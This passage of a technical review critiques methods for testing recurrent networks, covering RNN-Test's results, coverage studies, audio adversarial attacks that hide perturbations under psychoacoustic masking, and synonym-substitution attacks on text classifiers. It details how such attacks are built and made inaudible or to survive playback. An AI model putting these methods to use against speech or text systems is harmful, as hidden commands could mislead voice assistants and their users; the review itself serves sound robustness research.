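The main experiments used three networks and very few inputs:

- a two-layer LSTM language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, with the first 25 sentences of its test data as seeds
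- a spell checker trained on twenty popular books, with 160 misspelled sentences
- Mozilla's version of the speech recogniser DeepSpeech, with 20 recordings

Guo and colleagues compared RNN-Test with three baselines: random testing, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and DLFuzz. Random testing replaces a word or character at random, or adds Gaussian noise to a recording. DLFuzz, an earlier tool for image networks, combines a gradient attack with neuron coverage. FGSM and DLFuzz both used RNN-Test's procedure for turning a gradient into a word. The team ran each method three times.

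For the language model the measure is perplexity, which shows how poorly the model predicts a text of N words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 150 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 150 equally likely words. In the table, a higher perplexity or word error rate means worse performance.

| Model | Measure | Original | Random | FGSM | DLFuzz | RNN-Test, hidden-state coverage | RNN-Test, cell-state coverage |
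|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Perplexity | 150.46 | 229.97 | 240.07 | 233.35 | 285.13 | 277.44 |
| Spell checker | Word error rate | 5.63 | 7.10 | 7.19 | 7.07 | 7.40 | 7.49 |
| Spell checker | Success rate | – | 64.58% | 73.61% | 73.61% | 73.61% | 76.39% |
| Speech | Word error rate | 5.50 | 5.35 | 6.65 | 6.18 | 8.10 | 7.80 |
| Speech | Success rate | – | 40.67% | 90.00% | 67.50% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

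The scale of the word error rates is unclear. They cannot be plain ratios, since 5.50 would mean more than five errors per spoken word, and the paper elsewhere gives DeepSpeech's error rate as 16%. Comparisons within a row still make sense.

RNN-Test did best on all three models, but random changes produced much of the same effect on text. On the language model, replacing a random word raised perplexity 59% as much as RNN-Test did. On the spell checker, a random character change raised errors about 80% as much. RNN-Test's best success rate there was 2.78 percentage points higher than FGSM's, or about four sentences in 160.

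The speech result is stronger because RNN-Test raised the error rate by almost half, while random noise did not raise it. However, the paper doesn't give the strength of the random noise, so the noise may have been weaker than RNN-Test's perturbations. The gap between 90% and 100% success is also only two recordings.

The coverage term's contribution is hard to judge because the paper gives no performance results for the first half of the objective alone. With the coverage term alone, the language model's perplexity reached 238 at most, not much better than random replacement, and the speech error rate hardly changed. On the spell checker, though, cell-state coverage alone reached an error rate of 8.00, higher than any other method, including the full objective.

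Guo and colleagues also report that their measures guide the search better than neuron coverage, by 4.17% to 97.22%. The upper figure comes from the language model, where neuron coverage produced no mutants. They treated each whole hidden-state vector as one neuron, which gave the model only 20 neurons. At most four inputs covered all of them, leaving no uncovered neurons to guide the search. The testRNN team counted every entry of the vector as a neuron, which would have made full coverage harder to reach.

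### Performance loss as an oracle

RNN-Test counts a mutant as successful if the network performs worse on it than on the seed, by any amount, rather than requiring the label to change. For the language model, it reports no success rate, only a "generation rate", which is the share of seeds for which a method produced a mutant. Random replacement has a generation rate of 100% because it can always replace a word.

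Some mutants will do worse than their seeds by chance, as the speech results show. Random noise lowered the average error rate slightly, from 5.50 to 5.35, yet 40.67% of the noisy recordings counted as successes. With cell-state coverage as the only goal, the average was again 5.35 and the success rate was 55%. The oracle counts only the recordings that got worse, so the success rate can be high even when the mutations have not harmed the network's average performance.

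A deeper problem for the language model is that higher perplexity may be the correct response to the changed text. In the paper's example, RNN-Test changed "no it was n't black Monday", presumably a reference to the stock-market crash, to "no it was n't black $", and perplexity rose from 260 to 514. But "black $" is unlikely in English text, so a good language model should assign it a low probability.

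The same objection applies to the averages. The model processes ten words at a time, and over ten words, a rise in perplexity from 150 to 285 makes the whole text about 600 times less probable. One replacement word 600 times less likely than the original would explain the whole rise, even if the model predicted the other nine words as well as before.

That calculation assumes the model has to predict the altered word, but the paper doesn't make clear whether it does. If the model only has to predict the original words that follow, the objection still holds, because a reader who sees a dollar sign will also expect something different next.

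Perplexity can also rise without changing the text a model generates. In the same example, FGSM replaced "Monday" with "co." and perplexity rose by 45%, but the text the model then generated was identical to the original.

The oracle works better for the spell checker because a person can often still recover the correct answer. In one case, the network turned a damaged "theocean" into "the cocean". This is a real failure, since a reader can tell that the writer meant "the ocean". But the networks already failed on some of the seeds. The spell checker left "yur" uncorrected in one original sentence, and the speech recognizer transcribed one original recording as "the shop as closed on mondays".

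Guo and colleagues conclude that their inputs "appear benign to humans" because the tool changes only one word or character and the audio perturbations average less than 0.04 in Euclidean norm. They did not test this with human readers or listeners. The claim is clearly wrong for "black $", which any reader would notice, but more plausible for audio. The paper doesn't state the scale of the recordings. If it runs from −1 to 1 and a clip has 48,000 samples (three seconds at a common sampling rate), a norm of 0.04 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.0002 per sample, which is very faint.

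The paper says that no standard yet exists for recognising adversarial inputs when the output is a sequence. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, had already proposed one for machine translation: the change should preserve the meaning of the input and destroy the meaning of the output. They measure both. Let s be the similarity between the original and altered input, from 0 to 1, and let d be the relative loss in translation quality:

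d = (quality before − quality after) / quality before

If quality improves, d is set to 0. The attack succeeds if s + d > 1, meaning it damaged the output more than the input. For example, if translation quality falls from 0.50 to 0.30, d is 0.4. If the altered sentence's similarity to the original, s, is 0.75, the sum is 1.15 and the attack succeeds. If s is only 0.55, the sum is 0.95 and the attack fails, because the poor translation may simply reflect a poor input.

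Under this check, unrestricted gradient-based word replacement, which is close to what RNN-Test does, scored just under 1 on an LSTM that translates French into English. That score is the sum of its average similarity (0.743) and average loss (0.256). Swapping letters inside words scored 1.10. Restricting replacements to the ten nearest words scored only 0.93 because it damaged the output much less.

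The similarity scores come from chrF, which automatically compares short runs of characters. Michel and colleagues chose it after people rated 900 pairs of original and altered sentences on a six-point scale. chrF matched those ratings better than two more common measures, including BLEU, which RNN-Test uses to score outputs. RNN-Test could have applied the same check to the spell checker. The check would be hard to apply to a language model, because the text is both the model's input and what it has to predict.

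### The comparison with testRNN

RNN-Test's most striking result is on handwritten digits, where 69.6% of its test cases were adversarial with hidden-state coverage and 55.8% with cell-state coverage. The figures for testRNN are 1.3% with random mutation and 3.15% with targeted mutation. Guo and colleagues copied the testRNN figures from an early version of the testRNN paper instead of running it themselves, and the two sets of figures measure different things.

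RNN-Test works on one seed until it finds an adversarial input, then moves on, and reports one test case per seed. Its 69.6% therefore means it succeeded on 348 of 500 seeds. testRNN counts every mutant it makes, including many from the same seed. A somewhat fairer comparison uses the share of seeds with at least one failure. In the later results of Huang and colleagues, this share was 9% with random mutation and 16% with targeted mutation. On this measure, RNN-Test's rate is still about four times as high, instead of 22 times.

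The networks also differed. RNN-Test attacked a one-layer LSTM that was 96.88% accurate, and testRNN attacked a two-layer LSTM that was 98.7% accurate. Adversary rates depend heavily on the model. testRNN's rate is about 2% on digits but 16% in the run on clothing pictures that Berthier and colleagues describe. testRNN also rejects failures outside its radius, while RNN-Test has no such limit.

Even a perfectly matched comparison would mostly show that following a gradient works better than adding random noise, which was already well known. Guo and colleagues would have needed to run FGSM on the same digit network to show that inconsistent states are a good target, and they report no such test. No one checked whether the 348 altered images still showed the original digit.

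### Retraining the language model

If adversarial inputs reveal real weaknesses, training on them should improve the network. Guo and colleagues added 82.5 kilobytes of adversarial text to the language model's 5.1 megabytes of training data, retrained the model, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Data | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 43.227 | 43.695 | +1.1% |
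| Validation | 122.440 | 121.020 | −1.2% |
| Test | 117.53 | 102.75 | −12.6% |

The paper presents this as evidence that adversarial inputs reduce overfitting. But the improvement is more than ten times as large on the test data as on the validation data, and one would expect similar improvements because the model has not trained on either.

A likely explanation is that the added training text overlapped with the test data. The main experiment used the first 25 sentences of the test data as seeds, and RNN-Test changes only one word in each. If the 82.5 kilobytes of added text came from test sentences, the model trained on near-copies of the text it was later tested on. This is unconfirmed because the paper doesn't give the source of the added text, but the validation figure is safer to use.

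An improvement of 1.2% is small and could have come from having more text. A control with the same amount of ordinary or randomly altered text would have shown whether it did. Training a language model on mutants is also an odd way to improve it. A classifier can learn from an altered image because the tester supplies the correct label, but a language model is trained to predict the text itself, so training on "black $" makes it more likely to predict a dollar sign after "black".

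### Does coverage predict failures?

DeepStellar, testRNN and RNN-Test all rely on the assumption that reaching new internal states helps to find errors. Two studies challenged this in 2019. One of them, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, reports that adversarial examples are spread throughout the finely divided space that structural coverage criteria define, while natural inputs are very sparse in it. If failures are nearly everywhere, finding one in a newly covered region does not show that seeking coverage helped to find it.

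In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three methods and retrained it on the results, which gave 100 models. They calculated eight measures of coverage and two of robustness for every model, and found little correlation between coverage and robustness. Whether coverage helps testers find failures is a somewhat different question, because a test suite could expose many errors and still be poor material for retraining.

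Guo and colleagues checked their own coverage measures against model performance and found weak positive or even negative correlations. Unfortunately, they left out the figures "for brevity", although results on recurrent networks are rare. They conclude that high coverage does not indicate an effective method, but that coverage is still useful for guiding the search because it produces different perturbations from a plain attack. They support this with two-dimensional plots in which the perturbations from different objectives do not cluster together. Random perturbations would also differ from those of a plain attack, so the plots don't show that the differences are useful.

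In the revised testRNN paper, Huang and colleagues accept that coverage need not correlate strongly with adversarial inputs. They argue that its purpose is to make tests diverse while keeping them natural, so that testers don't use all their tests on one small region of the input space. This is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than their other conclusion, that the measures are strong at finding bugs. They also added harmless mutants to a test suite until coverage stopped rising, and found that adding adversarial mutants then raised it further. That suggests some link between coverage and failures, though the adversarial mutants may simply have been more heavily altered.

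Later studies of image networks mostly supported the critics. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images each and compared one coverage measure with the share of adversarial images in each set. The rank correlation was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* found that raising neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. This second finding weakens testRNN's reply because it suggests that diversity and naturalness can conflict, at least when neuron coverage is the target.

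*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) provides the best support for that reply. It confirmed that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient attacks, but retraining with gradient attacks did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven methods had found. The two approaches seem to find different failures, so a tester who uses only gradients would miss some.

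There is also some positive evidence for recurrent networks. *DeepCover* (2024) extracts a state machine from the network, much as DeepStellar does, and defines coverage over its states and transitions. On digits and spoken commands, the network's accuracy on test suites aimed at particular areas of the state machine differed significantly from its accuracy on suites drawn from all areas. This suggests that some states are riskier than others, though a significant difference can still be small.

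In their 2025 survey, Guo, Tao and colleagues still considered the link between coverage and failures an open question. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, have since tested it on transformer language models, with a control that most earlier work lacked. They started with 5,000 correctly classified texts and added either 5,000 adversarial versions or 5,000 harmless ones with similar alterations. For models of the type used in chatbots, the harmless texts raised neuron boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and the adversarial texts by 22.1. Across all coverage measures and models, the average difference was about 0.3 points. Nearly all of the increase that earlier studies attributed to adversarial inputs could therefore come from adding new inputs of any kind.

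The same study supports the claim about diversity. When Ren and colleagues replaced a varied test suite with altered copies of a few texts, coverage fell as expected in 44 of 56 cases. The main exception was NLC, a measure based on how neurons in a layer vary together. It fell whenever they added adversarial inputs, although adding tests should never reduce coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* criticises NLC for the same flaw.

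Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide the search for failures. Random mutation produced 1,589 adversarial texts in 10,000 attempts. Guiding the search by neuron coverage alone produced 1,604, and using three measures together produced 2,045, 29% more than random mutation. But the random baseline apparently altered only the original texts, while the guided search put mutants that raised coverage back in the queue and altered them again. Mutants with several edits are more likely to change the model's answer, but also to have changed meaning. Letting the random baseline alter its own mutants would show how much of the gain comes from coverage.

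## Speech recognition: perturbations masked by louder sound

DeepStellar and RNN-Test both altered speech recordings, but neither team had anyone listen to the results. Researchers who attack speech recognisers have studied audibility more closely. One study of a recurrent recogniser measured and limited perturbations in decibels. A second replaced the decibel limit with a model of human hearing and tested the result on listeners.

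Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, choose a sentence different from the one spoken and look for a perturbation that makes the recogniser transcribe exactly that sentence. This criterion is much stricter than RNN-Test's, which counted any rise in errors as a success. It also makes failures easy to recognise, because a network that transcribes a recording as a completely different sentence is wrong, provided that people still hear the original words.

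### Scoring a transcript without an alignment

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which uses LSTMs. The model divides a recording into 50 frames per second and gives a probability for each frame to every letter, the space and a blank symbol, ε. The target sentence does not specify which frame each letter belongs to, so the loss used to train DeepSpeech, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), adds up the probabilities of all the possible timings.

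An alignment assigns one symbol to each frame. To turn it into text, merge repeated symbols and then delete the blanks. The alignment *a a b ε ε b* becomes "abb", and without the blanks the last two letters would merge into one. The probability of a phrase p is the sum over every alignment π that produces it:

Pr(p | x) = Σ_π Πᵢ yᵢ(πᵢ)  and  CTC loss = −ln Pr(p | x)

Here yᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to the alignment's symbol in frame i. Suppose a recording has three frames and only two letters are possible:

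| Frame | a | b | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Five alignments produce "ab": *aab* (0.126), *abb* (0.168), *aεb* (0.126), *abε* (0.048) and *εab* (0.063). They add up to 0.531, so the loss is 0.63. A real recording has too many alignments to list, but dynamic programming computes the sum efficiently. The attack can then follow the gradient of the loss back through the LSTM to the individual samples of the sound wave.

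### Trading loudness against success

The attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC loss(x + δ, t)  subject to  dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

where t is the false sentence and c sets the importance of success relative to quietness. Whenever the search finds a perturbation that works, it lowers the loudness limit τ and continues until it can find no more. Loudness compares the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the recording:

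dBₓ(δ) = 20 log₁₀(max |δ|) − 20 log₁₀(max |x|)

At −20 dB the perturbation's peak is a tenth as high as the recording's, and at −40 dB a hundredth.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and chose ten false sentences for each. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, with an average distortion of −31 dB, meaning the perturbation's peak was about one thirty-fifth as high as the recording's. The 95% interval ran from −15 to −45 dB. Each extra character in the false sentence added about 0.1 dB of distortion. Erasing words seems to be much easier than inventing them, since making DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence required less than −45 dB, whereas making it transcribe classical music as speech required −20 dB on average.

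CTC loss unnecessarily keeps strengthening letters that are already correct. A second version of the attack fixes the alignment and, in each frame, penalises only the amount by which the highest-scoring wrong symbol exceeds the right one. (The published formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would penalise success.) The second version lowered the average to −38 dB. But its perturbations are only guaranteed to work when the recogniser picks the most likely symbol in each frame. With beam search, which compares several candidate phrases, the transcript often came close to the target without matching it. A tester should therefore run the complete recogniser, including the decoder it will use in practice.

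Making one adversarial recording took about an hour on a single graphics card, though ten could be made at once. The method handles each recording separately and doesn't try to build a varied test suite. DeepStellar evaluated its detector on 1,100 recordings of this kind.

### What a decibel limit leaves out

Carlini and Wagner did no listening test. They argue that a small enough perturbation will be imperceptible, and compare −31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. This is not very reassuring, since people can often hear the background noise once the talking stops. The measure also uses only the highest peak of each signal, so one loud word raises the limit for the whole recording, including the pauses.

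Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, examined whether such measures match what people notice. Researchers had conventionally treated anything below −32 dB as acceptable. The paper's web page has samples around this level and describes their perturbations as easily detectable. It also rates the samples on a stricter measure. A clip at −30 dB scores −13 dB on this measure, while one at −32 dB scores −7 dB, so the two measures rank the clips' distortion in opposite order.

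The problem persists in recent work. *TransferBreaker* (2026) limits the energy of its perturbations to about one five-hundredth of the speech energy and uses automatic scores to check quality. According to the paper, the noise may still be faintly audible in pauses.

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), twenty people rated speech with adversarial perturbations and, as a control, speech with white noise of the same energy. They consistently rated the adversarial versions higher, especially at louder levels, so how bad a perturbation sounds depends on more than its energy. One of the systems attacked, Seamless, is a transformer, not a recurrent network.

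### How a masking threshold works

In auditory masking, a loud sound hides a quieter one at a nearby frequency. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard sounds that listeners would not hear. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) uses masking to decide where in a recording to put a perturbation. The attack was against Lingvo, a speech recogniser with LSTM layers in both its encoder and decoder.

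The method computes a separate threshold for each short stretch of the recording:

1. Take a window of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, and measure the strength of each frequency in it. Set the strongest to 96 dB by convention. The next window starts 32 milliseconds later.
2. Find the maskers. These are peaks that a person could hear in silence and that are the strongest within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands.
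3. For each masker, calculate how loud a sound at every other frequency could be before a listener would notice it.
4. Add the effects of all the maskers to the threshold of hearing in silence.

For a masker with a level of P decibels at position b on the Bark scale, the threshold at its own frequency is

T = P − 6.025 − 0.275 b

The threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark below the masker's frequency. If the masker's level P is above 40 dB, the threshold falls more slowly above that frequency, by 27 − 0.37 (P − 40) dB per Bark.

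An 80 dB tone at 1,000 Hz (about 8.5 on the Bark scale) produces a masking threshold of 71.6 dB at its own frequency. The threshold is 44.6 dB one Bark lower, at about 850 Hz, and 59.4 dB one Bark higher, at about 1,165 Hz. According to the model, a 50 dB perturbation would therefore be audible at 850 Hz but inaudible at 1,165 Hz. A single decibel limit for the whole recording would allow that perturbation at both frequencies or at neither.

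The threshold is an estimate that depends on the assumed playback level, so a listener who turns up the volume may hear the perturbation. However, Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a pure tone, which makes their threshold more cautious because noise-like sounds hide more.

### Moving the perturbation under the threshold

The search penalises the perturbation wherever it exceeds the threshold θ:

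penalty = average over frequencies k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

where p(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k. Minimising this penalty and fooling the network at the same time proved difficult when the perturbation was large, so Qin and colleagues split the search into two stages.

The first stage lasts 1,000 iterations and ignores masking. It searches for a perturbation that makes the recognizer output the false sentence while keeping its peak amplitude within a limit. Every ten iterations, if the attack works, the limit shrinks by at least a fifth.

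The second stage lasts 4,000 iterations. It removes the limit on the perturbation's peak and minimises the network's loss plus α times the masking penalty. The weight α starts at 0.05. Every 20 iterations it rises by a fifth if the attack is working, and every 50 iterations it falls by a fifth if the attack is failing. The perturbation may become louder during this stage, as long as the speech masks the extra sound. Because the penalty is not a strict limit, parts of the perturbation may remain above the masking threshold.

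All 1,000 attacks succeeded. Lingvo transcribed every false sentence perfectly, whereas it transcribed only 58.6% of the clean recordings without a mistake.

### The listening test

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded three who answered obvious questions incorrectly. Each person did 20 tasks in one of three experiments. The researchers asked participants to wear headphones, let them replay the clips, and did not tell them the study's purpose. The clips came from 100 randomly chosen recordings. Each recording had two altered versions targeting the same false sentence, one with a masked perturbation and one made by Carlini and Wagner's method.

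| Question | Control | Carlini and Wagner's method | Masked perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (yes) | 19% for clean clips | 66% | 23% |
| Which of these two clips sounds more natural? (chose the clean one) | 50% expected from guessing | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two clips identical? (yes) | 85% for the same clip played twice | 24% | 76% |

Although 23% of listeners seemed to notice the masked perturbation, 19% also reported noise in the clean clips used as controls. The difference was not statistically significant, but it may not be zero. If the answers were spread evenly over experiments and types of clip, each percentage in the first row comes from about 170 answers, and the true difference could be anywhere from about −5 to 13 percentage points.

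The second experiment is more sensitive because listeners had to choose one clip from each pair. If they guessed whenever they heard no difference, choosing the clean clip 66% of the time means they heard a difference in about a third of pairs. In the third experiment they could answer "identical" when unsure, and the masked clips came much closer to the control. So the masked perturbations were hard to notice in a single clip but not imperceptible. Listeners improved by about 3% in the second half of the test, which suggests practice helps.

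Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, provide the clearest evidence against relying on decibels to judge audibility. They attacked another recogniser with recurrent layers. On average, their masked perturbations had about 37 times as much energy as those made by a version of Carlini and Wagner's method. Yet 25 listeners judged 36% of the masked clips to be clean, compared with 14% of those made by the Carlini and Wagner version and 82% of the originals. A limit on energy would therefore have favoured the perturbations that listeners noticed more often.

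Masking worked less well here than for Qin and colleagues. Listeners judged a masked clip identical to its original only 44% of the time, and when they had to choose which clip was the original, they were right 80% of the time. One possible reason is that Ettenhofer and colleagues distinguish tones from noise-like maskers, which allows louder perturbations. The two studies also used different recognisers, recordings and listeners.

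Lowering the masking threshold makes perturbations harder to hear. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) lowered the thresholds by 12 dB, which cuts the permitted amplitude to a quarter. They attacked programs that remove noise from speech rather than speech recognisers. These included Demucs, which contains an LSTM, and MP-SENet, which uses attention.

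Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers compared 12 pairs of clips in an ABX test, in which a listener hears two different clips and then decides which of them a third clip matches. They were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Schwarzer and colleagues could not rule out guessing using a conservative statistical test that allows for the same people and clips appearing repeatedly, but they acknowledge that a less conservative test might have ruled it out.

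They also tried using neural networks that predict speech quality as the goal of the attack, but the attack fooled those networks instead of making the speech unintelligible. Testers who want to replace listeners with an automatic score therefore can't use the score that guides the search as an independent check on the result. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) had 200 volunteers compare original and altered music, and concluded that existing automatic measures do not match human judgement well enough.

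### Do listeners still hear the same words?

Qin and colleagues did not ask anyone to transcribe the clips. If two clips sound identical, they presumably contain the same words. But an audible hiss does not make a sentence unintelligible, so a clip can fail the listening test and still be a fair test of a recogniser. Having people transcribe the mutant checks directly whether its label is preserved.

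Ettenhofer and colleagues had 25 participants transcribe one clip each. All of them transcribed it correctly, even though most of the altered clips were audibly noisy. Only about five people heard each of the five versions, so the test could easily miss occasional errors. One participant heard "please" in the background of an unmasked clip whose false sentence was "Please open the door".

A test can also go wrong if people can hear the false sentence, because the recogniser may then be right to transcribe it. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, checked for this after hiding short phrases such as "hello world" in music. They had 25 people listen to each of six clips. Between 32% and 56% heard something abnormal, but nobody wrote down the hidden phrase. Even with eight phrases to choose from, at most two people per clip picked the right one.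 The paper gives no results for unaltered music, so some of the reports of abnormal sound may be false alarms.

The largest transcription check is in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which attacked the transformers Whisper, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. The attack alters a neural network's internal representation of the speech and generates a new recording from it, rather than adding noise to the original. A decibel limit makes little sense for this attack because the whole sound wave changes.

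Liao and colleagues asked ten volunteers to judge two sets of 100 samples and to transcribe the altered speech. The volunteers' word error rate was 5.47%, compared with 75.43% for the small version of Whisper on altered speech. Whisper's rate on clean speech was 4.75%, so the volunteers' errors may be mostly ordinary transcription mistakes. Their low error rate is good evidence that the words were preserved. Liao and colleagues also report that 86% of altered clips were indistinguishable from the originals, but they give no figure for pairs of identical clips. In Qin and colleagues' test, listeners judged such pairs identical only 85% of the time.

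### Does the effect survive playback in a room?

Carlini and Wagner's perturbations stop working when played through a loudspeaker. This matters for a voice assistant, which receives sound through a microphone, but not for a service that transcribes uploaded files. Even slight random noise can cancel the perturbations. Making them withstand such noise took about 10 dB more distortion, and making them survive MP3 compression took about 15 dB more.

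Qin and colleagues simulated playback by adding the echoes of randomly generated rooms during the search. In 100 new simulated rooms, their masked perturbations produced the exact false sentence about half the time. They were also much easier to hear, with listeners reporting noise in 83% of the perturbed clips and 6% of the clean ones. The figure for clean clips had been 19% in the earlier test, and Qin and colleagues think it fell because clean clips stood out more beside obviously noisy ones. Rates from separate listening tests are therefore hard to compare, and each test needs its own clean controls.

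Success in a simulator may not carry over to a real room. Ettenhofer and colleagues measured the word error rate against the false sentence, so a low rate means the attack worked. Their masked attack, trained on simulated rooms, scored 26% in simulation. In a real office, with the loudspeaker 50 centimetres from the microphone, it scored 97% and never produced the full sentence. Matching the simulated echoes more closely to the office lowered the unmasked version's rate from 95% to 75%, and 8.4% of attempts then succeeded.

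Yakura and Sakuma played six adversarial clips through a real loudspeaker, and DeepSpeech transcribed the hidden phrase in all ten playbacks of each clip. But the phrases had only two or three words, and the perturbations were loud, in one case with nearly as much energy as the music. They also played hundreds of candidates and reported ones that worked every time, so the success rate on further playbacks might be lower.

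Two studies from 2026 tested attacks on transformers with real playback. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) combined masking with more than 700 simulated rooms. The best version worked in four of ten playbacks, and the perturbation still sounded like noise. Adding the masking penalty raised the success rate from zero, although it should have made the task harder. The improvement could be due to longer computation, since the masked version ran for 11.5 hours instead of one.

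Liao and colleagues played 100 altered sentences through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. The recogniser's word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for clean speech played the same way, so the room and equipment caused few of the errors. The attack only has to cause mistakes, which is easier than producing a chosen sentence. Liao and colleagues do not report whether people could still understand the re-recorded speech.

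## Text classification: synonym substitution and the judgement of readers

Text has no equivalent of a loud sound hiding a quiet one, so people who attack text classifiers mostly look for replacement words that readers may notice but that preserve the meaning. The 2016 attack on film reviews did not take meaning into account, and testRNN picks its synonyms at random. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues searched for combinations of synonyms that change the classifier's label.

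The main target was a 128-unit LSTM that averages its outputs over all the words of a film review. It labels 90% of unseen reviews correctly. The attack needs only the network's predicted label and confidence, not its weights or gradients.

### A genetic search through synonyms

The attack first needs a source of synonyms. Ordinary word embeddings are a poor source because they place words that appear in similar contexts close together, even opposites. For example, *AEON* (Huang et al.) reports a cosine similarity of 0.846, out of a maximum of 1, between "reject" and "accept" in BERT, a widely used transformer.

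Alzantot and colleagues therefore adjusted their embeddings with a method from *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016). The method takes lists of synonyms and antonyms and minimises an objective function with three terms. One pushes antonyms apart, one pulls synonyms together, and one keeps words near their original neighbours.

The basic operation of the attack replaces a single word:

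1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in the adjusted embeddings, and drop any that are more than 0.5 away.
3. Use a language model to score how well each remaining candidate fits the surrounding words, and keep the best four.
4. Run the LSTM with each of the four in place, and choose the one that gives the wrong label the highest score.

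The genetic search repeats this operation on a population of mutants:

1. Apply the operation to the original review 60 times, which gives 60 mutants with one change each.
2. Run the LSTM on all of them. A mutant's fitness is the score of the wrong label. If the fittest mutant already receives that label, stop.
3. Otherwise, keep the fittest mutant and make 59 children. For each child, draw two parents with probabilities proportional to their fitness, take every word from one parent or the other at random, and apply the operation once more.
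4. Return to step 2, for at most 20 generations.

If one parent contains "horrific acting, terrible plot" and the other "terrible acting, horrific plot", a quarter of their children will have both changes and a quarter will have neither, before the extra replacement. On average, a child inherits half of each parent's changes and gains one more, so the number of changes grows by about one per generation. Because both parents are versions of the same review, recombination is safer here than it would be in testRNN, which avoids it.

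Alzantot and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified reviews, shortened to 100 words, and allowed at most 20% of the words to change. The attack succeeded on 97% of them and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Applying the basic operation repeatedly to a single text, without a population, succeeded on only 52% and changed 19% of the words.

In one negative review, "terrible" became "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, "considered" became "regarded", and "kids" became "youngsters". The LSTM's prediction changed from negative with 78% confidence to positive with 60% confidence. No reader would call the edited review positive, so the error is a defect in the classifier.

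Twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the mutants, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. The paper gives no such figure for unaltered reviews, so some of the other 7.7% may be disagreement that the unaltered reviews would also have produced. The volunteers also rated each mutant's similarity to its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which Alzantot and colleagues describe as a small difference, although it is close to the middle of the scale.

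### TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, a faster attack that later studies of readers often examine. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's score changes, then works through the words from most to least influential. For each word, it collects up to 50 neighbours from the same kind of adjusted embeddings and keeps those that have the same part of speech and leave the sentence similar enough to the original. If any of them change the label, TextFooler uses the label-changing word that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise, it uses the word that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next position.

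TextFooler changed 5.1% of the words in long film reviews and reduced the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM, which reads text forwards and backwards, from 89.8% to 0.3%. On single sentences from reviews, it had to change 14.9% of the words to reduce accuracy from 80.7% to 3.1%. Two people labelled 100 of the altered sentences and their originals, and the labels agreed 92% of the time.

The similarity check has a flaw much like the one in testRNN's oracle. The paper's text describes comparing each candidate sentence with the original, but the published algorithm compares it with the sentence as altered so far, so a series of small changes could each pass while the sentence drifts from its original meaning.

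### Limits that are meant to preserve meaning

Attacks of this kind combine several automatic limits:

- **Embedding distance** restricts how far the new word may be from the old one.
- **Sentence similarity** restricts how far the whole sentence, or a stretch of words around the change, may move. A separate network, called a sentence encoder, turns each version into a vector, and the attack compares the two vectors.
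- **Grammar checks** require the same part of speech, a plausible score from a language model, or no new errors according to a program such as LanguageTool.
- **Edit limits** cap the share of words that may change.

Some attacks measure embedding distance as a cosine and others as a straight-line distance. For vectors u and v of length 1, separated by an angle θ, the two are related by

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

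The genetic attack's limit of 0.5 requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.875 if it is a distance, but only 0.75 if it is a squared distance. *TextAttack* (2020), a toolkit that reimplements many attacks, uses the squared version, which allows more substitutes. It also forbids changing the same word twice, a safeguard not mentioned in the 2018 description. Without it, a word could move a little further from the original with each replacement.

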